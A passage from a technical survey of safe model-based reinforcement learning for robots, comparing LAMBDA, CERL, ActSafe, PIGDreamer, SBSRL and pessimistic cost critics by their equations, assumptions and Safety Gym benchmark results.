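from the reward objective and then changes λ to max(0, λ + μ(C − d)). If λ + μ(C − d) is negative, a constant replaces the penalty and the constraint has no influence on that step. The quadratic term makes large violations disproportionately expensive. However, λ starts at 0.000001 and μ at 0.000000005, so at the beginning even an excess cost of 25 reduces the objective by less than 0.0001. The agent starts out almost unconstrained.

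### What LAMBDA achieved on Safety Gym

Safety Gym is a set of simulated robot tasks from 2019. A robot (Point, Car or the walking robot Doggo) has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and usually has a cost limit of 25. LAMBDA saw only first-person images. As and colleagues trained it for one million steps on the first three tasks in the table and two million on the others, with five random seeds. The last column converts their average cost per training step into a cost per episode.

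| Task | Final reward | Final cost (limit 25) | Average cost per episode during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.8 | 11.2 | 34 |
| PointGoal2 (more hazards) | 13.3 | 9.1 | 43 |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 36 |
| PointPush1 | 0.3 | 21.4 | 17 |
| PointButton1 | 5.4 | 21.7 | 38 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 46 |

LAMBDA's final policies were within the limit on all six tasks, which none of the baselines managed. During training, though, its average episode exceeded the limit on five of the six.

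The baselines were CPO (constrained policy optimisation) and two algorithms that use Lagrange multipliers, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. None of them uses a world model. The next table gives each method's reward as a fraction of an unconstrained PPO agent's reward. Excess cost is the final cost above the limit, as a fraction of the unconstrained agent's excess.

| Method | Reward, all six tasks | Reward without DoggoGoal1 | Excess cost | Training cost relative to PPO |
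|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBDA | 1.53 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.47 |
| CPO | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −0.01 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

LAMBDA's lead in average reward comes entirely from the walking robot, Doggo, where it scored 5.4 times as much as the unconstrained agent. CPO earned more on the other five tasks but exceeded the cost limit on all of them. The two Lagrangian baselines had slightly lower costs than LAMBDA during training. LAMBDA's clearest advantage in 2022 was that its final policy was safe and still earned a useful amount of reward, after far less experience than the 10 million steps (100 million for Doggo) used for the baselines' published results.

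In an ablation, As and colleagues replaced the two maxima with averages over the five models. The resulting agent was generally less safe and earned less reward, and it failed to solve PointButton1. This is evidence for the combined design, but it doesn't show how much safety the worst-case cost estimate added by itself, because the change also removed the optimism about reward.

They also removed the constraint, which brought no extra reward on PointGoal1, CarGoal1 and PointButton1, so safety on those tasks sacrificed almost no reward. This comparison measures the reward lost by having any limit, which is different from the reward lost by satisfying it under every plausible model.

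### CERL: a barrier before the limit

An agent that learns in the real world needs to stay within the limit throughout training. CERL addresses this with a different set of models and a different way of updating the policy. It trains an ensemble of recurrent state-space models in place of LAMBDA's draws from a single run, and its objective is

$$\max_\pi V_r^{(i)}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{j \in S} V_c^{(j)}(\pi) \le d$$

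CERL takes the maximum only in the constraint, where it uses the highest cost among the ensemble members. Reward comes from a single model i, but As and colleagues don't say which member that is or how many members the ensemble has.

The update rule is LB-SGD, a method from Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective. With C(π) as the worst-case cost,

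$$B(\pi) = V_r(\pi) + \eta \log\bigl(d - C(\pi)\bigr)$$

where η is a small positive number. As C approaches d, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity. The gradient is

$$\nabla B = \nabla V_r - \frac{\eta}{d - C}\,\nabla C$$

so the barrier acts like a Lagrange multiplier of η/(d − C). An ordinary multiplier rises after the policy has broken the limit, whereas this one rises as the policy gets close.

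For the robot with three microphones and η = 0.1, the barrier objective is highest when the robot uses a lead of four in about one run in eight and a lead of five in the rest. The worst-case risk is then 4.8%, just under the 5% limit, and the reward is 3.0, slightly below the 3.1 available exactly at the limit. The multiplier is about 42, the value the Lagrangian method hovered around. But the Lagrangian method reached that value after using unsafe leads of one, two, three and four. The barrier method can't start from a lead of one, because the logarithm of a negative margin is undefined. It has to start from a policy that is already safe, such as a lead of five, and cautiously reduce the margin.

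A large update could still jump across the barrier, so LB-SGD shortens its steps near the limit. Usmanova and colleagues prove that every policy along the way then satisfies the constraints with high probability. They also show that this caution requires more measurements. If the problem is convex and LB-SGD can only take noisy measurements of the objective and constraints, halving the permitted error requires roughly 64 times as many measurements, compared with 8 times for a leading method that knows the constraints in advance.

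The proof assumes a safe starting policy, smooth functions and unbiased gradient estimates. As and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are hard to verify for CERL. Smoothness is especially doubtful because the gradient of a maximum jumps whenever a different model becomes the worst case. Even if the proof did apply, it would guarantee only that the policy stays feasible according to the ensemble, whose models may be inaccurate.

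The experiments used the three Safety Gym tasks for the Point robot, with extra obstacles, a cost limit of 25 and five million training steps. CERL was the only method whose median cost over five seeds stayed within the limit throughout training, though a median can hide violations in one or two of the five runs. LAMBDA and CPO both took about 1.5 million steps, or 1,500 episodes, to get below the limit. At the end, LAMBDA earned slightly more reward than CERL on the goal-reaching task, and both outperformed CPO. As and colleagues published these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

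The CERL paper attributes most of the improvement to LB-SGD. Its comparison can't confirm this, because CERL also replaced SWAG with an ensemble and dropped the optimism about reward. ActSafe provided better evidence a year later.

### ActSafe: exploring to find more safe policies

An agent that collects data only under policies it already classes as safe may never learn enough to class a better one as safe. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides learning into two phases. In the first, the agent ignores the task and chooses, among the policies it classes as safe, the one that visits the situations about which it is most uncertain. As its uncertainty falls, more policies qualify as safe. In the second phase, it maximises the ordinary reward.

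The theoretical version uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a mean prediction μ(s, a) and an uncertainty σ(s, a) for the result of each action in each state. The plausible set contains every dynamics function that has stayed within a fixed multiple of σ from μ after each episode so far. A policy's pessimistic cost P is its highest expected cost over this set. The agent may add a new policy π to its safe set if a policy π′ already in the set satisfies

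$$P(\pi') + D(\pi, \pi') \le d$$

where D is an upper bound on the extra cost that could result from the differences between the two policies' actions. The theorem then states that

$$\Pr\bigl[\,V_c(\pi_n) \le d \ \text{ in every episode } n\,\bigr] \ge 1 - \delta$$

Unlike LAMBDA's and CERL's results, this covers the whole of training. The assumptions are demanding:

- The agent sees the full state and knows the reward and cost functions.
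- The true dynamics are smooth and belong to a known class of functions, with a known bound on their complexity. This takes the place of realizability.
- Random disturbances follow a normal distribution with constant variance.
- The designer supplies at least one safe policy at the start.

The theorem also bounds how many episodes the agent needs before it is nearly as good as the best policy it could safely reach. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on this bound, which grows with the sixth power of the episode length. For 1,000 steps that factor is 10¹⁸, so the bound is too large to help plan an experiment.

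As and colleagues tested this version on a pendulum and on a pole attached to a moving cart, with ten episodes of exploration each. They approximated the worst case with the highest cost among a set of simulated trajectories. ActSafe incurred no cost during learning. A variant that planned with the mean prediction alone broke the constraints, as did OPAX, an exploration method with no safety constraint. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than either. This is the cleanest test of pessimism in the three papers, because ActSafe and the mean-prediction variant differ only in whether the agent accounts for model uncertainty when it predicts cost.

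For images, ActSafe uses an ensemble of recurrent state-space models and CERL's barrier method. On paper the constraint is still a maximum over the ensemble. The implementation replaces it with a penalty on disagreement:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t \bigl(c_t + \kappa\,\lVert\sigma_t\rVert\bigr)\Bigr] \le d$$

Here σ_t measures how much the members' predictions differ at step t, and κ is a weight the designer tunes. At every step, the simulation picks one member at random to supply the next latent state. As in the redrawn microphone example, this switching tends to average out the differences between models, so nearly all the pessimism has to come from the penalty.

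A large enough κ does give an upper bound on the worst case. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, which assumes a visible state, the required weight is proportional to γ/(1 − γ) and inversely proportional to the size of the random disturbances. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, disturbances of 0.1 and the remaining constants set to one, it is about 3,000. A weight tuned for good performance could be far smaller, and the guarantee would then no longer hold. (Another option, which Vignola and colleagues adopt, is to enforce the limit on every sampled model jointly.)

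The three systems compare as follows.

| System | Source of the models | Reward objective | Pessimism about cost | Policy update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBDA | Five draws from one training run | Highest estimate | Highest estimate, for each starting state | Augmented Lagrangian |
| CERL | Ensemble | One model | Highest expected cost among members | Log barrier |
| ActSafe, theory | Gaussian process | Uncertainty, then the lowest estimate in the set | Highest expected cost in the set | None specified |
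| ActSafe, images | Ensemble | Disagreement, then reward | Penalty on disagreement | Log barrier |

In the Safety Gym experiments, every method first had 200,000 steps in which violations didn't count, because As and colleagues considered it impractical to expect safety from a randomly initialised network without prior knowledge. This is 4% of the five million steps in a full run, equivalent to 200 episodes under supervision. After that, with the limit again at 25, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than LAMBDA, CPO and BSRP-Lag (a method from the more recent SafeDreamer family) on all three Point tasks. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. Results were similar for the walking robot. As with CERL, the published evidence consists of learning curves, here averaged over ten seeds for the main comparison.

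When LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian replaced the barrier and the rest of ActSafe stayed the same, the agent earned slightly more reward but again violated the constraint throughout training, even after the warm-up. A worst-case estimate doesn't protect an agent whose update rule routinely oversteps the limit, so this result supports the earlier claim that CERL owed much of its safety to the optimiser.

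Another experiment tested pessimism with images. The agent trained for 300,000 steps in one simulator and then moved to another with different motors or floor friction. Versions without pessimism did not always transfer safely, particularly when they also lacked the barrier. But pessimism sometimes reduced the reward.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* criticises ActSafe for ignoring reward during its exploration phase, which means the agent may perform the task badly until that phase ends. But the exploration phase helps when rewards are rare. On three sparse-reward versions of the Point tasks, ActSafe did far better than an agent that pursued only the task reward, and its only violation was on the goal-reaching task. On a sparse cart-and-pole task, it learned from one million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. The limit had kept ActSafe in a smaller region, where it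 found the rewarding states sooner.

### PIGDreamer: extra sensors during training

LAMBDA and its successors make the agent cautious about errors in its model. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead addresses the hidden state, using privileged information that is available during training but not afterwards. For example, a simulator can report the exact positions of hazards and the robot's velocity.

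PIGDreamer trains two recurrent state-space models side by side, one on camera images and one on the privileged information. The policy receives only the camera model's latent state, while the critics and the predictors of reward and cost also receive the privileged model's latent state. An additional training term pulls the camera model's latent state towards the one it would infer with the privileged information, which trains the model to extract as much of that information as possible from images. After training, only the camera model and the policy remain. PIGDreamer has a cost limit and an augmented Lagrangian, but no posterior and no worst case over models.

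Huang and colleagues support the design with a theorem that they interpret as showing that agents without privileged information underestimate risk. The proof compares the best value achievable by an agent that sees the state with the best value achievable by one that doesn't, and the first is naturally at least as high. They treat cost in the same way, so the result concerns the highest cost that any policy could cause and doesn't establish that agents without privileged information underestimate risk. For a fixed policy and a correct model, a critic that sees only the history predicts the same average cost as one that sees the state. Privileged critics can still be easier to train.

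On the Guard benchmark, which includes legged robots, PIGDreamer's average reward was 10.7, compared with 4.5 for SafeDreamer, which has no privileged information. The paper reports this as a 136% improvement. Average cost was similar, at 4.6 for PIGDreamer and 4.2 for SafeDreamer. PIGDreamer took 28% longer to train.

Results on Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, are harder to interpret. The cost limit there was 2 instead of 25. Huang and colleagues report that PIGDreamer met this limit, and one of their tables lists costs between 0.9 and 2.0 on five tasks, but another lists 4.2, 6.8 and 12.5 on three of the same tasks. LAMBDA earned about as much reward as PIGDreamer in this comparison but exceeded the limit. On PointButton1, even an agent that kept its privileged information after training did no better, which suggests that the hidden state covered by this information was not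 the main obstacle there.

These results do not show how much harm comes from hidden state and how much from an uncertain model. In the microphone example, with a lead of two, hidden state accounts for a 3.0% risk, and wrongly assuming that a muffled microphone is clear adds 19.5 percentage points. Separating the two in a learned system would require training agents with and without privileged information, and with and without pessimism about the model, under the same limit. None of the four systems' papers includes that experiment.

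The available evidence is consistent with hidden state mainly reducing reward. On PointPush1, the box blocks the robot's view of the goal as it pushes. LAMBDA stayed within the cost limit but earned almost no reward. When As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task safely. On Guard, privileged information improved reward and left cost about the same. By contrast, model uncertainty was enough to cause violations on ActSafe's pendulum, where nothing was hidden.

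This contrast is partly a product of the method. An agent trained to meet a cost limit responds to poor visibility by giving up reward, so costs can look similar with and without the extra sensors. To measure the harm hidden state would cause by itself, one would have to take a policy that is safe with full information and run it without that information, without letting it adapt.

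## Constraints enforced on every sampled model: SBSRL

ActSafe's safety theorem relies on the highest expected cost over infinitely many dynamics functions. Nobody can compute that maximum in general, so in their experiments As and colleagues used approximations that the theorem doesn't cover. In SBSRL (Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning), Vignola and colleagues instead draw a finite number of dynamics functions and require the policy to respect the cost limit in each one. They prove that, with enough draws, this keeps the policy safe in the real environment with high probability. The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state.

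### The ideal problem and the sampled one

At each of the T steps in an episode, the environment moves from state s to

$$s_{t+1} = f^*(s_t, a_t) + w_t$$

where f\* is the unknown true function and w is random noise. As in ActSafe, the plausible set Fₙ after n episodes contains every function within βₙσₙ of a Gaussian process's mean prediction μₙ, where σₙ is its uncertainty and βₙ a known number. If V^f is the expected total under dynamics f, the ideal problem is

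$$\max_\pi V_r^{\mu_n}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{f \in F_n} V_c^{f}(\pi) \le d$$

SBSRL replaces Fₙ with M sampled functions and lowers the limit by a small margin Δ_ζ:

$$\max_\pi V_r^{\mu_n}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{f_m}(\pi) \le d - \Delta_\zeta \ \text{ for } m = 1, \dots, M$$

Checking a few samples can be enough, even though Fₙ is infinite, because only one function in it, f\*, is true. If one sample is close to f\*, the policy's cost under that sample is close to its real cost. Limiting the cost under every sample therefore also limits the real cost, without anyone having to know which sample is close. The highest cost among the samples may be far below the highest cost in Fₙ, but this doesn't affect safety as long as one sample is close to f\*.

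It also makes the agent less conservative. Fₙ bounds the function separately at every state, so its worst member can be wrong in the most harmful direction at all of them. In the patrol example, that member would have a leak in all ten corridors. Functions drawn from a Gaussian process vary smoothly and are rarely wrong in the most harmful direction at every state.

*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) proves the sampling result that SBSRL uses. It also compares sampling with an older method that takes the worst case independently at each step, using both to predict where a simulated car could end up during a 51-step lane change. The older method's predicted regions were uselessly large after 14 steps. With enough sampled functions, the predicted region stayed within the track for the whole manoeuvre.

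### How close a sample has to be

The margin Δ_ζ covers the remaining gap between the best sample and the truth. Suppose that in each of the N state variables, the sample differs from f\* by at most ζ at every state and action. From any given state, the two functions then predict normal distributions for the next state whose centres are at most ζ√N apart. If σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise and C_max the highest cost of a single step, this shifts the expected cost of the rest of the episode by at most TC_max · ζ√N/σ_w. The shift can occur at each of T steps, so

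$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta\sqrt{N}\,\frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}$$

The true cost exceeds the close sample's cost by at most Δ_ζ, and the constraint keeps the sample's cost at or below d − Δ_ζ, so the true cost is at most d.

With four state variables, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and noise of 0.1, the formula gives a margin Δ_ζ of 200,000 times ζ. To keep the margin to one unit of cost, a sample must match the true dynamics to within 0.000005, even though the noise moves the state by about 0.1 at every step.

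### How many samples the theory needs

The chance that one draw is close enough depends on two things. A draw must stay within ζ of some target function everywhere, which is already unlikely when the target is the prior mean. Mathematicians call this chance the small-ball probability and write it as exp(−φ(ζ)). The real target is f\*, which differs from the prior mean, and this lowers the chance further, by a factor of at worst exp(−B²/2). Here B bounds how far f\* departs from the prior mean, in a sense explained below. Multiplying over the N state variables gives

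$$p \ge \exp\Bigl(-N\bigl(\tfrac{1}{2}B^2 + \phi(\zeta)\bigr)\Bigr), \qquad M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-p)}$$

where p is computed at its lower bound and δ is the accepted chance that no draw is close.

With N = 4, B = 2 and δ = 0.05, the B²/2 term alone requires about 8,900 draws. If each state variable also has only a 10% chance of staying within ζ of the mean, the number rises to about 89 million. Prajapat and colleagues show that as ζ shrinks, the bound on M grows exponentially in a power of 1/ζ for the Matérn kernels, which allow fairly rough functions. For the smoother squared-exponential kernel, it grows more slowly, but still faster than any fixed power of 1/ζ.

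Prajapat and colleagues estimated the small-ball probability by simulation, then applied their version of the bound to two simulated systems. The next table compares their numbers with those in the SBSRL experiments.

| Experiment | Functions | How the number was chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Prajapat and colleagues, pendulum | 70 | From the bound, for a tolerance of 0.002 and 99.9% confidence |
| Prajapat and colleagues, car | 200, 20,000 and 20 million | Fixed in advance, with the tolerance from the bound at 99% confidence |
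| SBSRL, Gaussian processes | 30 | To match the computation used for ActSafe |
| SBSRL, neural networks | 5 | Enough in practice |

The pendulum needed only 70 functions because its unknown part was a single function of two inputs and because Prajapat and colleagues sampled after fitting the Gaussian process to 36 measurements. SBSRL's 30 functions would satisfy the bound at δ = 0.05 only if each draw had at least a 9.5% chance of being close to the true function.

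### What the designer has to know

The noise must be normally distributed, independent from step to step, and equally strong in every state variable. The designer must also supply the prior mean and the kernel, the function that determines how strongly the dynamics at one state constrain the dynamics at another. Each kernel defines a class of functions and a norm that measures a function's size and irregularity. The difference between f\* and the prior mean must belong to this class and have a norm of at most B.

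This assumption replaces realizability. SBSRL treats f\* as fixed, and the assumption doesn't require f\* to be one of the sampled functions, or even a typical draw from the Gaussian process. That distinguishes SBSRL from scenario optimisation, an older method that also enforces constraints on random samples. Scenario optimisation's guarantee covers a new draw from the distribution that produced the samples, so it applies to the real system only if that system is such a draw.

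SBSRL's strongest assumption is that, at the start of learning, at least one policy keeps its expected cost below the limit by some margin under every function in an initial band around the prior mean. The band bounds each state separately, so it includes functions that err in the worst direction everywhere. SBSRL avoids such functions once it is running, but its starting policy must be safe under all of them. Because the samples never leave the initial band, the starting policy continues to satisfy the sampled constraints, so the agent always has a safe policy available.

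### The safety guarantee and the role of data

Under these assumptions,

$$\Pr\bigl[\,V_c^{f^*}(\pi_n) \le d \ \text{ in every episode } n\,\bigr] \ge 1 - 2\delta$$

The guarantee also covers the final policy. One δ allows for the chance that no sample is close to f\*, and the other for the chance that f\* falls outside the Gaussian process's confidence intervals. As with the other methods, d limits the expected cost, not the cost of each run.

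SBSRL draws its functions once, before any data, and keeps all of them. After each episode, it clips them by moving any value outside the current confidence interval to the nearest edge. For example, if the true value is 2.0, a sample predicts 2.3 and the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.2, clipping moves the prediction to 2.2, which is closer to the true value. As long as the intervals contain the true function f\*, clipping never moves a sample further from it, so a sample that starts close stays close. An agent that selects models by posterior weight can discard the true one.

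The safety guarantee doesn't depend on learning. Vignola and colleagues point out that clipping to the initial band is enough for safety, and that later clipping only improves the reward. As the sampled models come closer together, more policies satisfy the constraints in all of them.

An agent could instead draw new functions before each episode, using the latest data. These would tend to be closer to the truth, but each new set is another chance to miss it, so the designer would have to divide δ among the episodes to keep the same overall guarantee.

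### Exploring without a bonus

Designers usually keep a cautious agent learning by adding a reward bonus for visiting uncertain states. If the bonus is too large, the agent wastes time on irrelevant states, and if it is too small, the agent stops learning.

SBSRL makes exploration a constraint. Let V_σ(π) be the total uncertainty ‖σₙ‖ that policy π is expected to encounter during an episode simulated with the mean dynamics. The agent must choose a policy with

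$$V_\sigma(\pi) \ge \frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma_w}{2\,G\,T\,\beta_n}$$

where ε is the permitted loss of reward and G is the larger of the maximum reward and maximum cost per step. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already meets this threshold, the constraint changes nothing. Otherwise the agent gives up some reward to gather more information, while staying within the cost limit in every sample.

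Eventually no policy that the agent classes as safe meets the threshold, and learning stops. The threshold is low enough that, for each of these policies, the predicted cost in every sample is then within ε of the true cost, and the reward predicted by the mean dynamics is within ε/2 of the true reward. The agent can then drop the exploration constraint and choose the policy with the highest predicted reward. That policy's reward is at most ε below that of the best policy in a certain comparison group.

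That group contains policies whose true cost is below the limit by slightly more than ε + Δ_ζ and that connect to a starting policy through a continuous series of policies with the same property. If the starting policy drives around the left side of an obstacle, and every policy between "left" and "right" hits it, the theorem gives no guarantee about how the agent compares with the best route on the right.

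Learning stops after at most n̄ episodes, where n̄ is the smallest whole number satisfying

$$\bar n \ge C\,\frac{\gamma(\bar n T)^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

γ measures the most that can be learned about the dynamics from a given number of observations. It grows very slowly for smooth kernels, so halving ε takes roughly four times as many episodes. The constant C contains the sixth power of the episode length, as in ActSafe's bound, so the result is more useful for proving that learning ends than for predicting how many episodes it will take.

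In practice, Vignola and colleagues treated the threshold as a tunable setting and kept it fixed across episodes. If it is too high, no safe policy can meet it for long, and the agent soon behaves as if it had no exploration constraint. A very low threshold slows learning. The safety constraint doesn't depend on this choice.

### Pendulum and cart-pole

Vignola and colleagues tested the Gaussian-process version on two tasks: swinging up a pendulum while limiting its speed, and swinging up a pole on a cart while limiting the cart's position. They compared it with ActSafe and with a variant that enforced the cost limit only under the mean dynamics. Over five random seeds, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and came close to the best achievable reward. The mean-only variant broke the limit on both tasks.

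SBSRL also learned the pendulum task faster than two versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five episodes on pure exploration. This is a fair test of the exploration constraint because both methods simulated uncertain dynamics in the same way.

However, that shared method redraws the functions at every step, which the theorem doesn't cover. SBSRL was just as safe when it drew 30 functions once and kept them, and its final reward on the pendulum was −190, compared with −185 for redrawing. On the cart-pole, both versions scored −275. Even the version that kept its functions used far fewer than the general bound is likely to require, and it discouraged violations with a fixed penalty instead of enforcing the constraints exactly.

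### Five neural networks and a race car

Gaussian processes become slow with large datasets, so Vignola and colleagues also built a version with an ensemble of five neural networks. They present it as a heuristic without the theorems' guarantees. Nothing ensures that any of the five networks is close to the true dynamics, and the agent has to learn the reward and cost functions as well. The agent updates its policy with an augmented Lagrangian, as LAMBDA does.

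This version is closer to a worst-case critic than LAMBDA is in one respect, because its cost critic takes the ensemble member's index as an extra input. A single network can therefore give a different cost estimate for each world model, which avoids the drawback of LAMBDA's shared critic without the need to train five separate critics.

The simulated tests covered five tasks from Safety Gym and RWRL (a benchmark of control problems with real-world difficulties), including a humanoid and a four-legged robot. The agent first trained on existing data from a mediocre and possibly unsafe policy. To account for variation at this stage, Vignola and colleagues trained five starting agents per task and continued training each with five random seeds. They compared SBSRL with two baselines. MBPO, a standard model-based method with no pessimism about cost, exceeded the cost limit on some tasks. SOOPER,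 the method from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, penalises uncertainty and switches to a fallback policy when necessary. The learning curves show SBSRL staying within the limit throughout training and earning more reward than the safe baselines, but no table of scores was published.

In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a target behind a row of tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. Cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and a limit of 15 allowed light contact. Vignola and colleagues collected 25,000 transitions, about seven minutes of driving, with a safe but suboptimal policy. They trained SBSRL's models and critics on these data, then let SBSRL learn on the real car for 75 episodes.

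In all three settings they also ran a version that applied the limit only to an average over the models:

| Setting | Models | Runs | SBSRL | Limit on the average only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and cart-pole | 30 | 5 per task | No violations, near-optimal reward | Violations on both tasks |
| Five simulated benchmarks | 5 | 25 per task | Within the limit throughout | Similar reward, less reliably safe |
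| Race car | 5 | 3 | Within the limit, more reward than the starting policy | Higher cost during training |

These comparisons are good evidence for checking every model, because little else differs between the versions. On the simulated benchmarks, the extra safety apparently reduced reward only slightly. However, three runs on one car are a small sample, and in every neural-network test the agent had already learned much of what it needed from the initial data.

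There is less evidence on how many models to use. On the simulated cart-pole task, five networks were enough to keep the agent safe throughout training. Larger ensembles stayed further below the limit but performed slightly worse, as one would expect from adding constraints. Networks trained on the same data may share errors that additional networks would not reveal.

### If the agent has only a history

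Part of the safety proof still holds when the state is hidden. Vignola and colleagues do not treat this case, but the step that compares two dynamics functions needs only a small change. When the policy chooses actions from the history h, the comparison tracks the pair (s, h) through the episode. Given this pair, the action is the same under both functions, and the next state is still normally distributed around each function's prediction. The next observation depends only on that state, so the same margin Δ_ζ is sufficient if both functions share a correct observation model. If the observation model is also uncertain, each sample needs its own observation model, and the margin needs another term for the difference between these models.

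The number of draws doesn't depend on data either, so an agent with hidden states could sample functions from the prior, clip them to the initial band and keep the safety guarantee, provided some history-based policy is safe throughout the band. But it would have no valid way to improve, because the proof fails once the agent starts learning.

A Gaussian process learns from pairs of states and next states, which this agent never observes. The agent has to infer the states and the dynamics together, and *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) notes that their joint posterior generally has no closed form. SBSRL's confidence intervals are then unavailable, so they can't justify clipping.

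Lefringhausen, Srithasan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-Based Optimal Control with Performance Guarantees for Unknown Systems with Latent States*, sample from the joint posterior instead. Their algorithm alternates between drawing a plausible sequence of hidden states given the current model and drawing a new model given those states. The samples eventually approach the correct distribution, but no one can say in advance how many early samples to discard. Successive samples also resemble each other, so Lefringhausen and colleagues keep only some and assume these are independent.

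SBSRL requires the constraints to hold in every sampled model. For a control rule chosen without looking at the samples, 100 runs without a violation show with 95% confidence that the probability of a violation is at most 3%. This is a scenario guarantee, so it assumes that the true system is a random draw from the prior. The 3% is an average over the posterior, so a model with 3% of the posterior weight could violate the constraints every time. For a non-Gaussian distribution, SBSRL's guarantee for a fixed true system would require a new bound on the number of draws, since the existing bound relies on the Gaussian form.

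Exploration is a harder problem when states are hidden. The bound on the number of episodes depends on the fact that visiting an uncertain state and observing the next one always reduces the uncertainty there. With hidden states, a visit may reveal nothing, just as listening never reveals that the microphone's channels are swapped. Zaccaria and colleagues cite a result that learning a near-optimal policy in an unknown POMDP can take exponentially many samples. Any useful bound would have to assume that observations are informative about the states that matter.

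In the race car experiment, the agent treats the last five measurements and control inputs as the state, 45 numbers in all, to compensate for delays in the sensors and motors. Lefringhausen and colleagues warn that models based on such windows cannot distinguish disturbances that move the system from errors that affect only the measurement. If the two differ, predictions over many steps without new measurements are systematically wrong, and SBSRL needs such predictions to estimate a policy's cost. The car's motion-capture system tracks its full seven-dimensional state, so the experiment doesn't test how well a window works when the sensors miss part of the state.

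## Pessimistic critic ensembles and what they cost in reward

SBSRL and the image-based systems estimate how high a policy's cost could be by running it in several world models. A design that needs less computation trains critics directly on recorded experience and makes their cost estimates pessimistic, either by raising one critic's predictions or by taking the highest prediction from several critics. Experiments with these critics help show how caution reduces reward, although the critics don't describe alternative environments.

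### How an inflated cost estimate loses reward

An agent with a reward critic Q_r, a cost critic Q_c and a Lagrange multiplier λ improves its action a in state s by following

$$\nabla_a Q_r(s,a) - \lambda\,\nabla_a Q_c(s,a)$$

Only the slopes of the two critics appear here. Suppose a car is choosing how much room to leave around a hazard, and its true expected cost falls steadily from 10 at no distance to 0 at one metre. A critic that adds 5 to every estimate still has the correct slope, so it steers the car correctly, although any rule that compares its estimates with a limit of 5 will reject nearly everything. A critic whose estimates fall only from 10 to 9 over the same metre is worse, because its slope is a tenth of the true one and λ has to be ten times as large to push the car away from the hazard equally hard. The larger λ also multiplies the critic's small errors. Far from the hazard,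 where the true slope is zero, those errors can outweigh the reward and push the car in arbitrary directions.

Bethell and colleagues blame this flattening for much of the reward that cautious agents lose. They mainly criticise the conservative safety critic, a 2021 design that trains the critic to overestimate cost by penalising low predictions for new actions. They argue that it blurs the difference between dangerous and merely unfamiliar actions, and that under a high λ it can mark nearly every action as unsafe, leaving the policy with no information about which way to move.

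The robot with three microphones, by contrast, lost reward because it had to meet the limit even with a muffled microphone. Its worst-case critic had a perfectly informative slope. A better critic can recover reward lost to a flat estimate, but not reward that the constraint itself requires the agent to give up.

### The Uncertain Safety Critic

The remedy that Bethell and colleagues propose, the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), is a single cost critic that is pessimistic only where it lacks data. For each recorded state and action in a training batch, it computes the score

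$$u(s,a) = g^\top \Bigl(\sum_i g_i g_i^\top + \nu I\Bigr)^{-1} g$$

where g is the gradient of the predicted cost with respect to the network's parameters, the g_i are the same gradients for every sample in the batch, and ν is a small constant. The score is high when few other samples constrain the parameters that this prediction depends on. If the critic were a table with one entry for each state and action, u would be 1/(n + ν), where n is the number of times the pair appears in the batch.

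The weight on pessimism is log(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above the batch average. Since each sample is part of its own batch, u is always below 1 and the weight is always below about 1.4. In the table example, a pair that appears once has a weight of about 0.7, or 1.4 if doubled, and one that appears ten times has a weight of about 0.1, or 0.2 if doubled. USC therefore works mostly by reducing pessimism where there are data.

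This weight multiplies a penalty that is meant to raise the predicted cost of random actions relative to the recorded action. The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, so minimising it lowers the predicted cost of the random actions. This may be a misprint, and it is worth checking the formula against the released code before reimplementing the method.

A second step, refinement, moves the predicted costs of the most uncertain samples in each batch towards an average over their nearest confidently predicted neighbours, with closer neighbours counting more. Another penalty keeps the critic from changing too much at once. Refinement smooths the estimates but adds no observations, so it can lower the critic's measured uncertainty even though the agent has no new information about the environment. If a narrow hazard lies between two safe points in the data, averaging the neighbours will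 give it a low cost.

Bethell and colleagues tested USC on four driving tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a robot arm (FetchReach) and a running robot with a speed limit (HalfCheetah). All the agents in the table use DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and the first has no safety mechanism. Each entry gives the average reward and then the average cost per episode during training, over five runs.

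| Task | Cost limit | DDPG alone | Standard critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1 | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5 | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.02 |
| CarButton2 | 5 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
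| FetchReach | 5 | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
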